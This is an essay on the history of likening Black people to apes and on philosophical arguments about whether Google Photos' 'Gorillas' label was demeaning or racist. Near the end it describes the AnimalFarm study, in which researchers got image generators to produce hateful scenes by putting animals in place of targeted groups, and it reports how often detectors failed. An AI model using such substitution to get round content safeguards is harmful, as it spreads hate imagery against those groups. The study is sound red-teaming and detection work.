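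Most people met the comparison in popular entertainment. The Tarzan books, which began in 1912, put a white man in charge of an African jungle and portrayed the apes there as nearly human and the Black people as nearly apes. The film *King Kong* came out in 1933, while Americans were following the case of the Scottsboro Boys, nine Black teenagers falsely accused of raping two white women. In 1935, two artists who sympathised with the boys published a picture story about the case. One image shows the boys beside a newspaper with a headline about rape, while a huge black ape drags away a white girl. The artists evidently expected readers to recognise the comparison and see that it was harming the boys.

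In Africa the comparison was an everyday insult. Whites in the Belgian Congo called Black people "macaques", and the Portuguese in their colonies called them "macacos". In a popular story that no record supports, Patrice Lumumba told the Belgian king at the Congo's independence ceremony in 1960 that the Congolese were no longer his monkeys. Many Africans evidently liked to think he had said it.

Cartoonists have also drawn the Irish and the Japanese as apes, and *Simianization* (Hund, Mills and Sebastiani, 2015), a collection of essays, includes a chapter on the Japanese case. Hund and Mills suggest four reasons why the comparison became associated above all with Black people: Africa has several kinds of great ape, white people saw Africans as the most physically different from themselves, Europeans respected Asian civilisations more than African ones, and, most importantly, hundreds of years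 of slavery had marked Black people as natural inferiors.

The presence of apes in Africa can't be the main reason for the comparison, since orangutans live in Asia and Ireland has no apes at all. The case that slavery led to it is stronger, though historians disagree about which came first. Steven R. Smith explains in *Decidedly Different* that some think racial prejudice led to slavery, but that English attitudes were still ambivalent in the seventeenth century. Torquemada's story predates the main English slave trade, but it doesn't clearly predate slavery, because Portuguese ships had been carrying enslaved Africans to Europe since the 1440s.

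### Ota Benga at the Bronx Zoo

In September 1906 the Bronx Zoo in New York exhibited Ota Benga, a Congolese man in his early twenties, in its Monkey House. He came from one of the forest peoples whom Europeans called pygmies, the word Tyson had used for his chimpanzee. Samuel Verner, a former missionary, had brought him to the United States for the St Louis World's Fair of 1904. At the zoo Benga shared a cage with an orangutan. A sign gave his height and weight and advertised showings every afternoon that month. Thousands came, and the New York Times reported that people followed him around the grounds, poked him in the ribs, tripped him up and laughed at him.

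A group of Black Baptist ministers protested within days. Their leader, James Gordon, who ran an orphanage in Brooklyn, said that Black people were "worthy of being considered human beings, with souls". He also objected, as a Christian, that the display seemed to advertise Darwin's theory. The zoo's director, William Hornaday, replied that the exhibit was purely ethnological. In an editorial, the New York Times claimed not to understand the emotion, called pygmies "very low in the human scale", and dismissed the suggestion that Benga belonged in a school instead of a cage.

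By the end of the month the zoo had let him go to Gordon's orphanage. He later worked in a tobacco factory in Lynchburg, Virginia, and in March 1916 he shot himself. The Wildlife Conservation Society, which runs the zoo, apologised in July 2020, nearly 114 years after the exhibition. It also condemned the racist theories of two of its founders, Madison Grant and Henry Fairfield Osborn.

If Hornaday was sincere, he did not aim to degrade anybody, but he chose the cage and could see how the crowd was behaving. Neither the ministers nor the people who later apologized treated his scientific purpose as an excuse.

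### The experiments in "Not Yet Human"

Open comparisons of Black people to apes became rare in mainstream American media in the later twentieth century. In *Not Yet Human* (2008), Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues used five experiments and one study of newspapers to test whether people still made the association.

The first experiment tested 121 male students at Stanford, of whom 60 were white and seven were Black. Images flashed on a screen for 30 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice them. Some students were shown Black faces, some white faces, and some a meaningless drawing. They then watched blurred drawings of animals become clearer over 41 frames, and pressed a key when they could tell what the animal was. On average, they recognised apes at frame 20.2 after Black faces, 22.8 after the meaningless drawing, and 26.2 after white faces. The faces made little difference to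 how soon they recognised other animals.

The results were similar for white and non-white students and did not vary with their answers to questionnaires about racial prejudice. White faces delayed recognition by about 3.5 frames, while Black faces sped it up by about 2.6. So the experiment is at least as much evidence that people dissociate white faces from apes as that they associate Black faces with them.

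The second and third experiments reversed the order. White male students were exposed to hidden drawings of apes, or to a jumbled drawing, and then saw two faces side by side. A dot replaced one of the faces, and the students pressed a key to show which side it was on. People find a dot faster if they are already looking where it appears. When one face was Black and the other white, students who had been exposed to the ape drawings were faster when the dot replaced the Black face, while the others were faster when it replaced the white face.

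The third experiment used line drawings of a Black face and an Asian face to check whether apes simply make white people look at any outsider. After being shown ape drawings, students took about 600 milliseconds to find the dot at the Black face and 820 at the Asian one. Without the ape drawings, there was no reliable difference. But the experiments collected very little data for something as variable as reaction time. Each student did only one trial, and with 58 students in one experiment and 49 in the other, each of the four conditions had about 12 to 15 people.

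In the fourth experiment, 65 white male students at Pennsylvania State University took an implicit association test with names and animal words. They responded faster when typically Black names shared a response key with ape words than when those names shared one with big-cat words. Other people had rated the big-cat words as more violent and more African than the ape words, so associating Black people with violence or Africa doesn't explain the result. The students' dislike of Black people, as measured by a second implicit association test, doesn't explain it either.

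The researchers also asked these students which stereotypes they had heard of. Only 9 per cent, about six people, said they knew of one that likened African Americans to apes, hardly more than the 6 per cent who claimed to know a made-up stereotype that African Americans like to whisper. Ninety-four per cent knew the stereotype that African Americans are violent. Goff and colleagues conclude that people can absorb the ape association from images and metaphors without knowing that it exists. Some students may have been embarrassed to admit knowing it, although nearly all of them admitted knowing the stereotype about violence.

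In the fifth experiment, another 115 white male students were exposed to hidden words for apes or big cats, then watched a two-minute video of police officers beating a suspect. A photograph at the start led some students to believe the suspect was Black and others to believe he was white. They then answered four questions about how justified the violence was, on a scale from 1 to 7. For the Black suspect, the average was 3.88 after ape words and 2.90 after big-cat words. For the white suspect, it was 2.86 after ape words and 3.13 after big-cat words, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

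Average approval of the beating was almost a full point higher among participants given ape words than among those given big-cat words, but only when the suspect was Black. All four averages were below the middle of the scale, so even the group that approved most did not, on the whole, think the beating was justified. No group was given neutral words, so the ape words may have raised approval or the big-cat words may have lowered it.

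For the last study, conducted outside the laboratory, the researchers collected 788 Philadelphia Inquirer articles about 153 defendants who faced a possible death sentence between 1979 and 1999, and counted words that made readers think of apes. Coverage of the 138 Black defendants contained an average of 8.5 such words per defendant, compared with 2.2 for the 15 white defendants. Among the Black defendants, the average was 12.7 for those juries sentenced to death and 6.2 for those they spared. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number of articles, the severity of the crime and several other factors.

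According to the paper's summary, the first group were more likely to be "executed by the state", but Pennsylvania executed only three people in those two decades, so the finding is about death sentences. It is the hardest of the six results to interpret. The list of 35 words includes "brute", "hairy" and "jungle", but also "howl", "pounce", "stampede" and "collar", which suggest other animals at least as readily. The researchers checked the list by showing readers each word in its sentence, and at least half named an ape or monkey each time. But a reporter may use savage language for an especially savage crime, and no rating of severity fully captures how savage a crime was. Some of the articles may also have appeared after the verdict, too late to influence a jury.

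### Later measurements

Since 2008, psychologists have become wary of small experiments with hidden images or words, because other teams could not replicate many of the results. Four of the six studies in *Not Yet Human* are of this kind, so its precise figures deserve less trust than its general finding that the association exists.

Goff, Jackson and colleagues report in *The Essence of Innocence* (2014) that police officers' association of Black people with apes predicted racial disparities in their violence towards children. Police violence matters more than students' opinions of a video, but the finding is a correlation. Officers may use more force because they associate Black people with apes, or they may have come to make that association while working in a violent job.

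*All human social groups are human, but some are more human than others* (Morehouse, Maddox and Banaji, 2023) provides much more evidence, from association tests given to more than 61,000 people. White Americans said that all groups were equally human, but were quicker to pair "human" with white people, and "animal" with Black, Hispanic or Asian people, than the reverse. Black participants showed no such bias when the test compared Black and white people. Further tests suggested that the bias came more from a link between "white" and "human" than from any link between "Black" and "animal". This fits the lopsided result of the first experiment with blurred animals. But the tests used animals in general, so they don't confirm a specific association between Black people and apes.

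### Whether dehumanisation explains cruelty

Goff and colleagues describe dehumanisation as a step towards denying people the protection of moral rules, after which others may do anything to them. In *Less Than Human* (2011), the philosopher David Livingstone Smith similarly argued that people ordinarily have strong inhibitions against killing or tormenting other human beings, and that thinking of the victims as subhuman weakens these inhibitions.

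Kate Manne, also a philosopher, doubts this in *Down Girl* (2017). She argues that recognising someone as human means seeing that he can be a friend, but also a rival, an enemy or an upstart. People who commit atrocities often humiliate their victims, blame them and make them beg, which makes sense only if the victims have human minds. Manne applies the point to animal insults, noting that calling a rat a rat does not insult it. When a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, called Black protesters animals, he could demean them only because they would understand him.

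Several of the historical cases fit her account well. The sailor's joke about the chimpanzee depended on its target being able to feel insulted, and the man returned the insult. Long said outright that planters knew enslaved people were human. The New York Times defended Benga's exhibition while placing him on "the human scale". The crowd's behaviour is less clear evidence. People poked Benga and laughed at him, but the sailors on the Guinea voyage also tormented the chimpanzee, so such cruelty doesn't prove that the crowd saw Benga as human.

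The psychologist Harriet Over makes related objections in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). People also compare groups they like to animals, as when they call soldiers lions. Propagandists who liken a group to vermin usually also call its members criminals or traitors, which only humans can be. Over also argues that experiments often mistake dislike for dehumanisation. If researchers ask only about admirable human traits, participants will seem to deny humanity to any group they dislike, even though they may readily attribute equally human traits, such as spite or arrogance, to that group.

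Smith replies in *Making Monsters* (2021) that people can see their victims as human and subhuman at the same time. We respond automatically to a human face and voice, and can't easily stop. But we may also believe people in authority who tell us that a group is subhuman, whatever its members look like. This contradiction makes the group's members seem uncanny, like monsters in human form. Smith thinks this helps explain why the violence against them can be so extreme, since people feel no need to humiliate or torture ordinary rats.

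This accounts for the evidence that perpetrators recognise their victims as human. But if both signs of recognition and signs of its absence fit the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. Smith could answer that his theory predicts horror, whereas Manne's predicts resentment or contempt. By that test, his theory fits the lynching of Black men whom white newspapers called beasts better than it fits the laughing crowds at the Bronx Zoo. Perhaps the comparison works differently on different occasions.

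This dispute matters less to the history of the ape comparison than one might expect. Goff and colleagues themselves observe that even the early anthropologists did not call Africans nonhuman, only less human than whites. Whether people sincerely believed in such a ranking, half believed it or merely enjoyed the insult, they used the comparison to tell Black people that they ranked lower. The comparison can degrade people even if everyone involved knows that they are human, which is one reason a label that nobody believes can still offend. The stronger claim, that such comparisons cause violence by making people forget that their victims are human, remains doubtful.

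### The comparison today

The comparison still appears in advertising and online. *Dehumanization and Perceptions of Immoral Intergroup Behavior*, a psychological study, opens with a 2018 H&M advertisement showing a Black boy in a sweatshirt that read "coolest monkey in the jungle". H&M apologised and withdrew it. Facebook, whose software produced the "Primates" prompt, now has a rule against dehumanising comparisons that specifically mentions Black people and apes. But according to the Oversight Board's *Planet of the Apes racism*, the company at first left up a 2023 post comparing Black men in France to the film's apes, and removed it only after the board, which reviews such decisions, asked about it.

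In 2025, people used AI-generated monkeys and gorillas to mock Black people in videos that spread on TikTok. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one video, which caricatured Black women as a gorilla in a pink wig, had 3.9 million views before it was removed. Images like these can also end up in the web collections that developers use as training data.

*AnimalFarm* tests how easily image generators produce hateful pictures with animals in place of people. The researchers took 65 hateful scenes about Asian, Black, Jewish or Muslim people from the message board 4chan and from Wikimedia Commons, and asked the generators for the same scenes with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu dolls. Of 14,250 planned requests, 88.3 per cent led to a picture that human judges rated hateful. The most cautious system, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, produced one for two-thirds to three-quarters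 of requests, depending on the task. These figures don't measure how often people make such requests.

Programs that detect hateful pictures also did badly. The best of them, GPT-5.5, caught 73.9 per cent, and a specialised safety model called LlavaGuard caught 28 per cent. In some of the pairs examined, a detector reacted to a racist caricature of a human face but hardly at all to the same features on a cat. The researchers therefore tried a method in which one program describes the picture, a second rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, and a third judges the result. This method caught 92.7 per cent of the hateful pictures in a test set and wrongly flagged three of 3,650 harmless ones.

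However, none of the five characters was an ape, and the method might work less well on apes. A picture of a cat in a racist scene is hateful because of the scene, which remains when a person replaces the cat. If the picture shows only a gorilla with a Black celebrity's hairstyle and clothes, the animal itself is the insult, and replacing it with a person would remove the hateful content the detector is meant to find.

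## Whether an unintended label can demean, and what history adds

The people who made the gorilla videos on TikTok were mocking Black people, presumably knowingly, while the program that filed Alciné and his friend under "Gorillas" wasn't mocking anybody. This difference may not matter much on an expressive account, since what matters there is what an output conveys about a group. Deborah Hellman, an American legal philosopher, developed the best-known account of this kind. It concerns discrimination in general, so it needs some adjusting to fit a photo label.

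### Hellman on demeaning

Most of the distinctions we draw between people are harmless. For example, nobody under 40 can become president of Germany (Reinhardt 2024, *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*), and few younger Germans feel wronged by this. Hellman argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans. At the launch of her book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, she said that demeaning treatment conveys that someone is not of equal worth and comes from somebody with power relative to that person. So a pupil who calls the headmaster a pig insults him but can't really demean him.

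Hellman thinks we have to interpret an act to find out what it conveys, considering who did it, what words they used and the setting. Just asking the person who did it or the person on the receiving end isn't enough. The setting includes the past, so a distinction that divides people the way an old injustice did is more likely to demean.

One of Hellman's examples comes from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. In apartheid South Africa, Black prisoners had to wear shorts, while prisoners whom the state classed as white or Asian wore long trousers. In the English upper-class tradition, boys wore shorts until they were about eight, and men wore trousers. Putting a grown man in shorts because he was Black marked him as a boy, even if he had never heard of the custom or happened to like shorts. Hellman doesn't rest her case on discomfort, since shorts are practical in a warm country.

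The shorts may also have done ordinary harm, because winters on Robben Island, where Mandela spent 18 years, are cold and wet. More importantly, the officials who made the rule very probably meant to keep Black men subordinate. The rule is therefore good evidence that treatment can demean people without harming them in other ways, but it is little help in deciding whether treatment can demean people when nobody intends it to.

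White people in the segregated American South commonly refused to call Black adults "Mr" or "Mrs". As a better test, suppose a hotel there buys badge-printing software that gives reception staff a title and a surname but gives only a first name to kitchen staff, nearly all of whom are Black. The programmers live in Denmark and were trying to save space. Most people would probably agree that the badges put the kitchen staff in an old and humiliating position, and that the hotel should change them however innocent the reason. It is less clear that they would call the badges racist.

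### From prison rules to algorithms

Reinhardt argues that Hellman's account suits algorithms particularly well. Algorithms have no intentions, so under a theory that required an intention to demean, no algorithm could demean anyone. The developers may not have intended the result either. People also often don't know how a program has classified them, so they can't feel demeaned by the classification, but on Hellman's account whether it demeans them doesn't depend on how they feel.

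If a theory implies that algorithms cannot do this sort of wrong because they have no intentions, that counts against the theory only if we already think they can, which Google's defenders deny. Still, someone who accepts Hellman's account for prison rules needs a reason not to apply it to software.

Hellman's account may not fit this case exactly, because it concerns distinctions between people, while the photo classifier separated pictures of gorillas from pictures of other things. If its errors fell mostly on dark-skinned people, as those of later image models did, it was in effect sorting people by colour. If the label was a fluke, the classifier hardly distinguished between people at all. But it would be odd if whether the label demeaned someone depended much on which of these was true. A prison laundry that gave one Black man shorts by mistake would also have marked him as a boy for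 the day. It seems better to apply Hellman's idea of demeaning to single outputs, whether or not they belong to a pattern of discrimination.

Reinhardt finds a gap in Hellman's account. We can tell from context which acts demean people, but we also need a reason why demeaning them is wrong, and that reason shouldn't vary with context. Hellman answers briefly that demeaning people violates their moral equality. Reinhardt turns instead to Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*, according to which we owe every person respect. For Kant, this duty only requires us to refrain from acts that deny people's dignity. We don't have to revere them or feel anything in particular about them.

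Reinhardt's answer, unlike Hellman's, involves no comparison. If an app labelled every human being "gorilla", it would rank nobody below anybody else. Hellman could then object only on behalf of those for whom the word had a special meaning, while Reinhardt could say that the app denied everyone the respect they were due.

But a duty needs someone to owe it, and a program can't owe anything. Reinhardt leaves open who has the duty, and whether bystanders must respond when they see somebody violate it. The Kantian addition explains why a person should not write "Gorillas" over Alciné's picture, and why Google had to remove the label once it knew about it. It doesn't explain in what sense the label was wrong on the Sunday evening before anyone at the company had seen it.

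### Racism as disrespect

Demeaning someone isn't obviously the same as racism, but the philosopher Joshua Glasgow offers a way to connect them. In *Racism as Disrespect* (2009), he defines a thing as racist if and only if it is disrespectful towards members of a racialised group as members of that group. The thing can be a belief, an action, a person, a policy or a whole country. Under this definition, a waiter who ignores a Black customer because he ignores everyone is disrespectful but not racist, since he doesn't disrespect the customer as a Black person.

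Pierce (2014), in *Structural Racism, Institutional Agency, and Disrespect*, objects that this doesn't work for institutions. Only persons can respect others or fail to, and nobody thinks an earthquake disrespects the people it kills. If a law or an institution is disrespectful, its disrespect must come from people somehow. The disrespect can't depend only on the people who run the institution now, because then a racist institution would stop being disrespectful when its last racist member died. Perhaps it depends on the people who set the institution up.

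Glasgow thinks even this isn't always necessary. He imagines a society that abolishes slavery and segregation without paying reparations. Two hundred years later nobody has any racist attitudes, but lenders still give the best mortgages to people with the most assets, so the descendants of the oppressed group still have worse homes. Glasgow calls this racist. Pierce agrees but can't see where the disrespect is supposed to come from.

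Pierce adds his own case of a mostly Black community surrounded by landfills, refineries and sewage plants, where rates of cancer and asthma are more than twice the normal ones. The companies came because land was cheap, and the residents consented when asked because the town badly needed jobs. Although everyone treated everyone else with respect, Pierce thinks the situation is racist because Black communities have to choose between health and work more often than white ones do. He concludes that we need separate accounts of structural and individual racism. In his view, structural racism is an unjust distribution of benefits and burdens, while disrespect may explain the racism of individuals.

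The "Gorillas" folder fits neither account well. It didn't distribute benefits or burdens, and no individual chose the label. If the program learned the comparison from racist captions, Pierce could trace the disrespect to the people who wrote them. Otherwise he might have to say that the folder wasn't racist, although it looks much more like disrespect than a mortgage policy does.

Hellman's account could help Glasgow here. If an output can demean people because of what it conveys in its setting, there can be disrespect without a disrespectful agent. A "No Blacks" sign in a shop window is disrespectful even if the shop has a new owner who hasn't noticed it. Pierce could fairly reply that the sign's disrespect still traces back to an agent, the person who painted it.

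### Taking the history away

Yonatan Zunger, who had answered Alciné on Google's behalf, explained in a 2017 essay why the error mattered so much. The system had mislabelled white people too, perhaps as dogs or seals, but those mistakes didn't matter much. Nobody had thought to teach the system how people had dehumanised Black people by comparing them to apes. "That context is what made this error so serious and harmful," Zunger wrote, in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Can an Algorithm Be Racist?* He didn't say that the history made the error racist.

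A program that labels the white toddler a seal may have made the same kind of mistake as Google's did, and for a similar reason, such as a grey snowsuit. But nobody has ever used seals to rank white people, so her parents learn only about the software, not about what anyone thinks of their daughter.

A white man whom the program labels "gorilla" might be offended, since the word suggests that he is large, hairy and stupid. But the insult is only about him, so his white neighbours have no reason to mind. In the 1870s, when cartoonists were drawing the Irish as apes, the same label on an equally pale Irishman would have conveyed something about Irish people. An Irishman today would probably just be puzzled, because few people still make the comparison. So skin colour isn't essential, and an old insult seems to demean a group only while people still recognise it.

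Whether the label would still demean a Black man if history had been different depends on how much of that history we remove. If Europeans had enslaved Africans but had compared them to oxen, "gorilla" would at first be little worse than "seal", though people who already despised Africans might soon take it up. If there had never been any racial hierarchy, the label would be merely odd. In either case the program, the pixels and the score could be the same as they were in 2015, so nobody could tell from the software alone whether its label was demeaning.

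That assumes the error was purely visual. If the program learned the comparison from captions, it probably would not have produced the label had nobody ever made the comparison. The history would then be part of what caused the label, as well as part of what it means.

Suppose that racists had invented the ape comparison in 2013 and that by 2015 everyone on the internet knew it. The label would still have demeaned Alciné. To demean someone, a label needs a meaning that people now recognise, and the comparison's centuries of use matter largely because they are why so many people recognise it. But that history also connects the label to slavery and to Ota Benga's cage, which a two-year-old insult would not do. Not every demeaning tag needs a long history. Katzman and colleagues mention the tag "costume" on a picture of a religious group's wedding clothes, which treats a tradition as fancy dress.

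Finally, suppose the program stores the label but nobody ever sees it. Sahlgren's master's thesis, *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect* (2020), accepts that algorithmic discrimination may in some cases be morally neutral if it stays secret. Sahlgren finds this striking but defensible, because we have other reasons to want transparency, such as trust and accountability. The thesis is about high-stakes decisions such as credit scoring and sentencing. If the conclusion holds for any of those, it should be easier to accept for a photo label, because the label can't cause anyone to be denied a loan.

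If a man writes a racist insult in his diary and then burns it, the page still recorded his contempt. A label that nobody sees has no contemptuous author and no reader, so it is hard to say what could make it demeaning. Such cases are probably rare, however, because photo services store labels so that people can search for them. After Google's first repair, Alciné still got two photographs when he searched for the word. A stored label that nobody has seen could therefore still hurt someone later.

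### Two people who said they didn't mean it

In January 2018, H&M advertised a "coolest monkey in the jungle" hoodie on a Black boy. A white boy modelled another hoodie from the same range, with a slogan about being a jungle survival expert. Nobody showed that anyone at H&M had meant an insult, and the company said it hadn't meant one. But it also said it had got this wrong, and that even unintentional racism should be eradicated. The Black boy's mother, Terry Mango, thought the whole issue was unnecessary and told the critics to stop crying wolf.

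In May 2019 Danny Baker, a BBC radio presenter, tweeted an old photograph of a couple with a chimpanzee in smart clothes after the birth of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex's son. His caption said the royal baby was leaving hospital. The duchess's mother is African American. Baker deleted the tweet and apologised, saying he had meant a joke about royalty and circus animals and had not thought about race. He said he would have used the same picture for any other royal birth, but the BBC sacked him.

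If Baker was telling the truth, he treated all royal babies alike, much as a classifier with no category for race treats all photographs alike. The picture would have been a feeble joke about the monarchy if the baby had been white, but it repeated a racist insult when used for this baby. Treating everyone the same was no defence, because the same picture conveys different things about different people.

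We shouldn't read too much into the reactions, since companies and broadcasters also want to protect their reputations. The H&M and Baker cases also differ from Google's in an important way. Somebody at H&M presumably looked at the boy and the words together, and Baker picked his own photograph, so each had a chance to notice, but nobody at Google is known to have seen the folder before Alciné did. Many people evidently don't accept a lack of intent as a full excuse, but they might not call something demeaning if no person had chosen it.

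### A label with no speaker

Mind Matters answers no to the question in its title, arguing that the output "has no opinion". This reflects the natural thought that an insult requires someone to say something. If the tide happened to arrange pebbles into an insult, nobody would have insulted anyone. Perhaps the same is true of a label that a program calculates.

The philosopher J. L. Austin developed speech act theory, which distinguishes the words someone utters, what they do in uttering them, and what happens as a result. In Corvi and colleagues' example, "Can you pass the salt?", the words in that order are the locutionary act, requesting the salt is the illocutionary act, and the arrival of the salt is a perlocutionary effect. In one tradition, the speaker's intention determines what an utterance means. A classifier intends nothing, so on that view the label "Gorillas" over a photograph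 would be a string of letters without meaning.

Corvi and colleagues agree that AI systems have no intentions, but conclude that their outputs can still demean people. They base an output's meaning on uptake, the process in which a hearer works out what an utterance is for. People understand a program's words through the same conventions they use with one another, and such programs would be of little use if they didn't. Corvi and colleagues also suggest that we can treat the tags on a picture as generated language. Their list of demeaning acts includes equating a group with animals, babies, diseases or objects. They say that all of these dehumanise people, and none requires a speaker who means it.

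This applies better to a photo app than to pebbles. Google offered its headings as descriptions, and people relied on them to find their pictures, expecting "Skyscrapers" to contain skyscrapers. In that sense, "Gorillas" was a false description of two people. But the mistake was about their species, and a critic can say that it implies nothing about anybody's worth. Nobody who saw the screenshot thought Google was claiming Black people were apes.

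A tourist who repeats a slur that he takes for a local greeting has said something insulting, because the meaning of the words comes from other people. The people he meets can truthfully tell him so and still accept that he hasn't insulted them. This seems the best description of the folder too, which had a demeaning meaning although nobody was demeaning Alciné. Someone who thinks that only an act can demean will deny that this meaning was enough to demean him, while someone who thinks that being marked as inferior is bad in itself will say that the folder had already marked him that way, for anyone to read.

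Corvi and colleagues' framework has two difficulties here. They say that an utterance can entrench a social hierarchy only if it first draws attention to the hierarchy, by mentioning either the hierarchy or a group within it. The word "Gorillas" doesn't mention a racial group. Only the photograph shows the group, and they concede that their framework would need some adaptation for images. They also say that entrenchment occurs when the system generates the output, although they make the output's meaning depend on a human hearer. It is hard to see how both can be true if nobody ever reads the label.

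Work on monuments gives another way to think about meaning when no speaker is present. Lim (2025), in *Commemorative Artefactual Speech*, examines how statues, coins and memorials communicate. Typically, an authorised member of a group uses an object to declare that someone or something is worth remembering. The object's setting also matters a lot. For example, Churchill's statue in London gains prestige from standing in Parliament Square that it wouldn't have in a hotel lobby. Lim also borrows a distinction between what an artist means and what the artwork means, so a monument can convey something its sculptor never intended.

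Monuments still have people who commission them, so the parallel is incomplete. But Lim treats authorisation as typical, not strictly required, and says that speech without it can still count. Google authorised its app to describe people's pictures to them, though nobody authorised this description. A receptionist who blurts out an insult on the telephone similarly speaks only partly for the firm, and the firm will usually feel obliged to apologise. Lim is cautious about applying Austin's theory to objects, because commemoration has no fixed procedure, as christening a ship does. Labelling a folder has none either, so it would be unwise to rest the whole case on speech acts.

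Benjamin Eidelson (2015) disagrees with Hellman. He argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it involves an attitude of disrespect for the personhood of the people it disfavours. If so, a demeaning social meaning isn't enough to make an act wrong in that way. The tourist shows no disrespect until somebody explains the word to him and he says it again. Similarly, we know of no disrespect behind the label in June 2015, but there would have been some if Google had learned of it and left it up out of indifference.

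That seems right about blame but less convincing about the hotel badges, which the kitchen staff could reasonably resent before anyone had been disrespectful in Eidelson's sense. Sahlgren applies a slightly modified version of Eidelson's theory to algorithms, but still says that demeaning social meaning can make algorithmic discrimination wrong, as can the harm it does and the stigma it reinforces. The two theories may therefore differ little in practice.

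### Different readers

If a label's meaning depends on how people take it, it may seem to depend on which people are looking. H&M's critics and Terry Mango took the same hoodie very differently, and some Google Photos users have probably never come across the ape comparison. It would be awkward if the folder demeaned Alciné in Brooklyn but stopped doing so whenever someone who had never heard of the comparison looked at his phone.

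Some of this variation comes only from differences in what people know. Lim points out that the pose of Churchill's statue in Parliament Square copies a photograph of him inspecting bomb damage to the Palace of Westminster. Visitors who don't know this miss part of what the statue conveys, but the statue still conveys it. A child who giggles at the "Gorillas" folder similarly misses part of what the label conveys.

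Computers can easily miss this kind of context too. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, looked for demeaning language in machine-written captions. One of their methods, a search for words from a list, flagged 28 of 14,560 captions for one collection of web pictures, including one that described "a crazy clown". They tested separately for captions that call Black men "boys", because the word is demeaning only in a particular context. A list of insulting words for people would probably miss "gorilla" as well. Katzman and colleagues say that listing the offensive pairings of tags and pictures in advance takes extensive background knowledge, and that nobody is likely to think of them all.

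People who know the history can still disagree about whether a label demeans. Parents of every colour call their children monkeys, and a Black family might affectionately write "our little monkey" under a photograph. When a multinational company prints something similar on a hoodie, the affectionate reading is still possible but much less natural. Hellman's method requires judgement in such cases, and it won't always produce an answer that everyone has to accept. "Gorillas" is an easier case than "monkey", because hardly anyone uses it as an endearment.

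### Hurt and harm

Someone could accept that the history matters and still say that it only made the error more hurtful. If you bump into a man with a badly bruised arm, you hurt him more than you would hurt someone else, but the bruise doesn't make the bump an assault. On this view, the history likewise explains why Alciné was upset and why Google should have been especially careful, but it doesn't make the mistake racist.

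The comparison with a bruise works only up to a point. If the history mattered only through hurt feelings, the label would have been no worse than "seal" had Alciné laughed. Hellman would say that it demeaned him anyway, just as the shorts demeaned a prisoner who liked wearing them. The meaning of the ape comparison is also public, unlike one man's bruise, so a Black person who has never suffered from it can see what the label conveys, and so can a white person.

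The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen wouldn't separate meaning from harm in this way. He argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off. A defender of this view can say that the shorts harmed the prisoners by humiliating them or lowering their standing. If the shorts did neither, it is less obvious that the prisoners had anything to complain about. This is a serious challenge to Hellman, since much of her example's force comes from our suspicion that the prisoners did mind.

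A harm-based account is also easier to test. For the folder, we would look at the distress of the people who saw it and at any effect on how others regard Black people. But *Is Discrimination Harmful?* argues that such accounts have a problem with discriminatory killing, because one needs controversial metaphysical assumptions to say that being killed left the victim worse off. Accounts based on meaning or on mental states don't have this difficulty. Killing is remote from photo labels, but the problem gives us some reason to doubt that harm is all that can be wrong with discrimination.

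Even if the label demeaned Alciné, we need a further premise to call it racist. Glasgow's definition would be enough, and so would Blum's view that a team logo can be racist because it demeans a group. On either view, the history helps make the label racist as well as more hurtful. Glasgow requires disrespect towards Black people as Black people, and the history connects a picture of two particular friends with Black people in general. Without that history, the label was at most rude to two individuals. Someone who thinks racism must involve ill will can accept that the label demeaned Black people and still not call it racist.

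### Power

Hellman also requires power, and Google plainly had some over its users, since it chose the categories and wrote the headings, while Alciné could only complain. But Google had the same power over any white man it labelled "gorilla", so its power can't explain why the two cases differ.

Baker's tweet is a harder case for Hellman, because a radio presenter has very little power over the royal family. If her requirement of power applies to individuals, he couldn't have demeaned the baby. If it applies to groups, he could have, because white people have long had power over Black people. But then, Reinhardt argues, the requirement is redundant in such cases, because the history of the racial categories already includes the difference in power. She also thinks the requirement is sometimes false, since we can fail to express the respect we owe someone without having any power over them.

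Glasgow also doubts that racism requires power, but says that his definition is neutral on the question. Pierce accepts that members of a minority can have racist attitudes towards white people, but adds that these attitudes usually lack institutional support, so they may be immoral without amounting to the kind of systematic injustice that Black people face.

Software strengthens the doubts about whether a label needs power behind it to demean. Suppose a Black student writes a photo app, and it labels a Black billionaire "gorilla". She has no power over him, but the label conveys the same thing Google's label did. It would probably matter less, because few people use her app and nobody treats it as an authority. The power that comes from reach and authority seems to affect how much damage a demeaning label can do more than whether it demeans.

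## How people use the word "racist" and judge machines

Philosophers who disagree about the "Gorillas" folder often appeal to what "racist" ordinarily means. Garcia wants a definition to fit everyday talk about racism. Those who complain of conceptual inflation often say that ordinary speakers reserve the word for the very worst people. Researchers can check these claims about how people talk. Psychologists have also tested how angry people get when a machine, rather than a person, discriminates.

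### Whether a thing can be slightly racist

In *'Extremely Racist' and 'Incredibly Sexist'* (2023), the philosophers Liao and Hansen searched 1.9 billion words of website text from 20 countries to find out whether "racist" works like "dirty" or like "clean". One smudge makes a table dirty, but a table is clean only if it has no smudges. If "racist" worked like "clean", only the most extreme cases would count. The magazine The American Conservative seemed to assume this in 2018, when it pointed out that some people hold far more offensive racial views than Donald Trump and asked what to call them if Trump was a racist.

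English speakers say "slightly dirty" and "almost clean" more readily than "almost dirty" and "slightly clean". The table gives the number of times each adjective appeared with each modifier, and what share of the adjective's uses that was.

| Adjective | All uses | With "slightly" | With "almost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirty | 44,220 | 31 (0.070%) | 2 (0.005%) |
| clean | 114,465 | 2 (0.002%) | 21 (0.018%) |
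| racist | 32,058 | 22 (0.069%) | 5 (0.016%) |

"Racist" appears with "slightly" about as often as "dirty" does. Liao and Hansen conclude that in ordinary English a thing needs only a little racism in it to be racist. The last column fits their conclusion less well because, relative to sample size, "almost racist" is nearly as common as "almost clean". But "almost racist" appears only five times, and Google searches in July 2021 found about six times as many results for "slightly racist" as for "almost racist".

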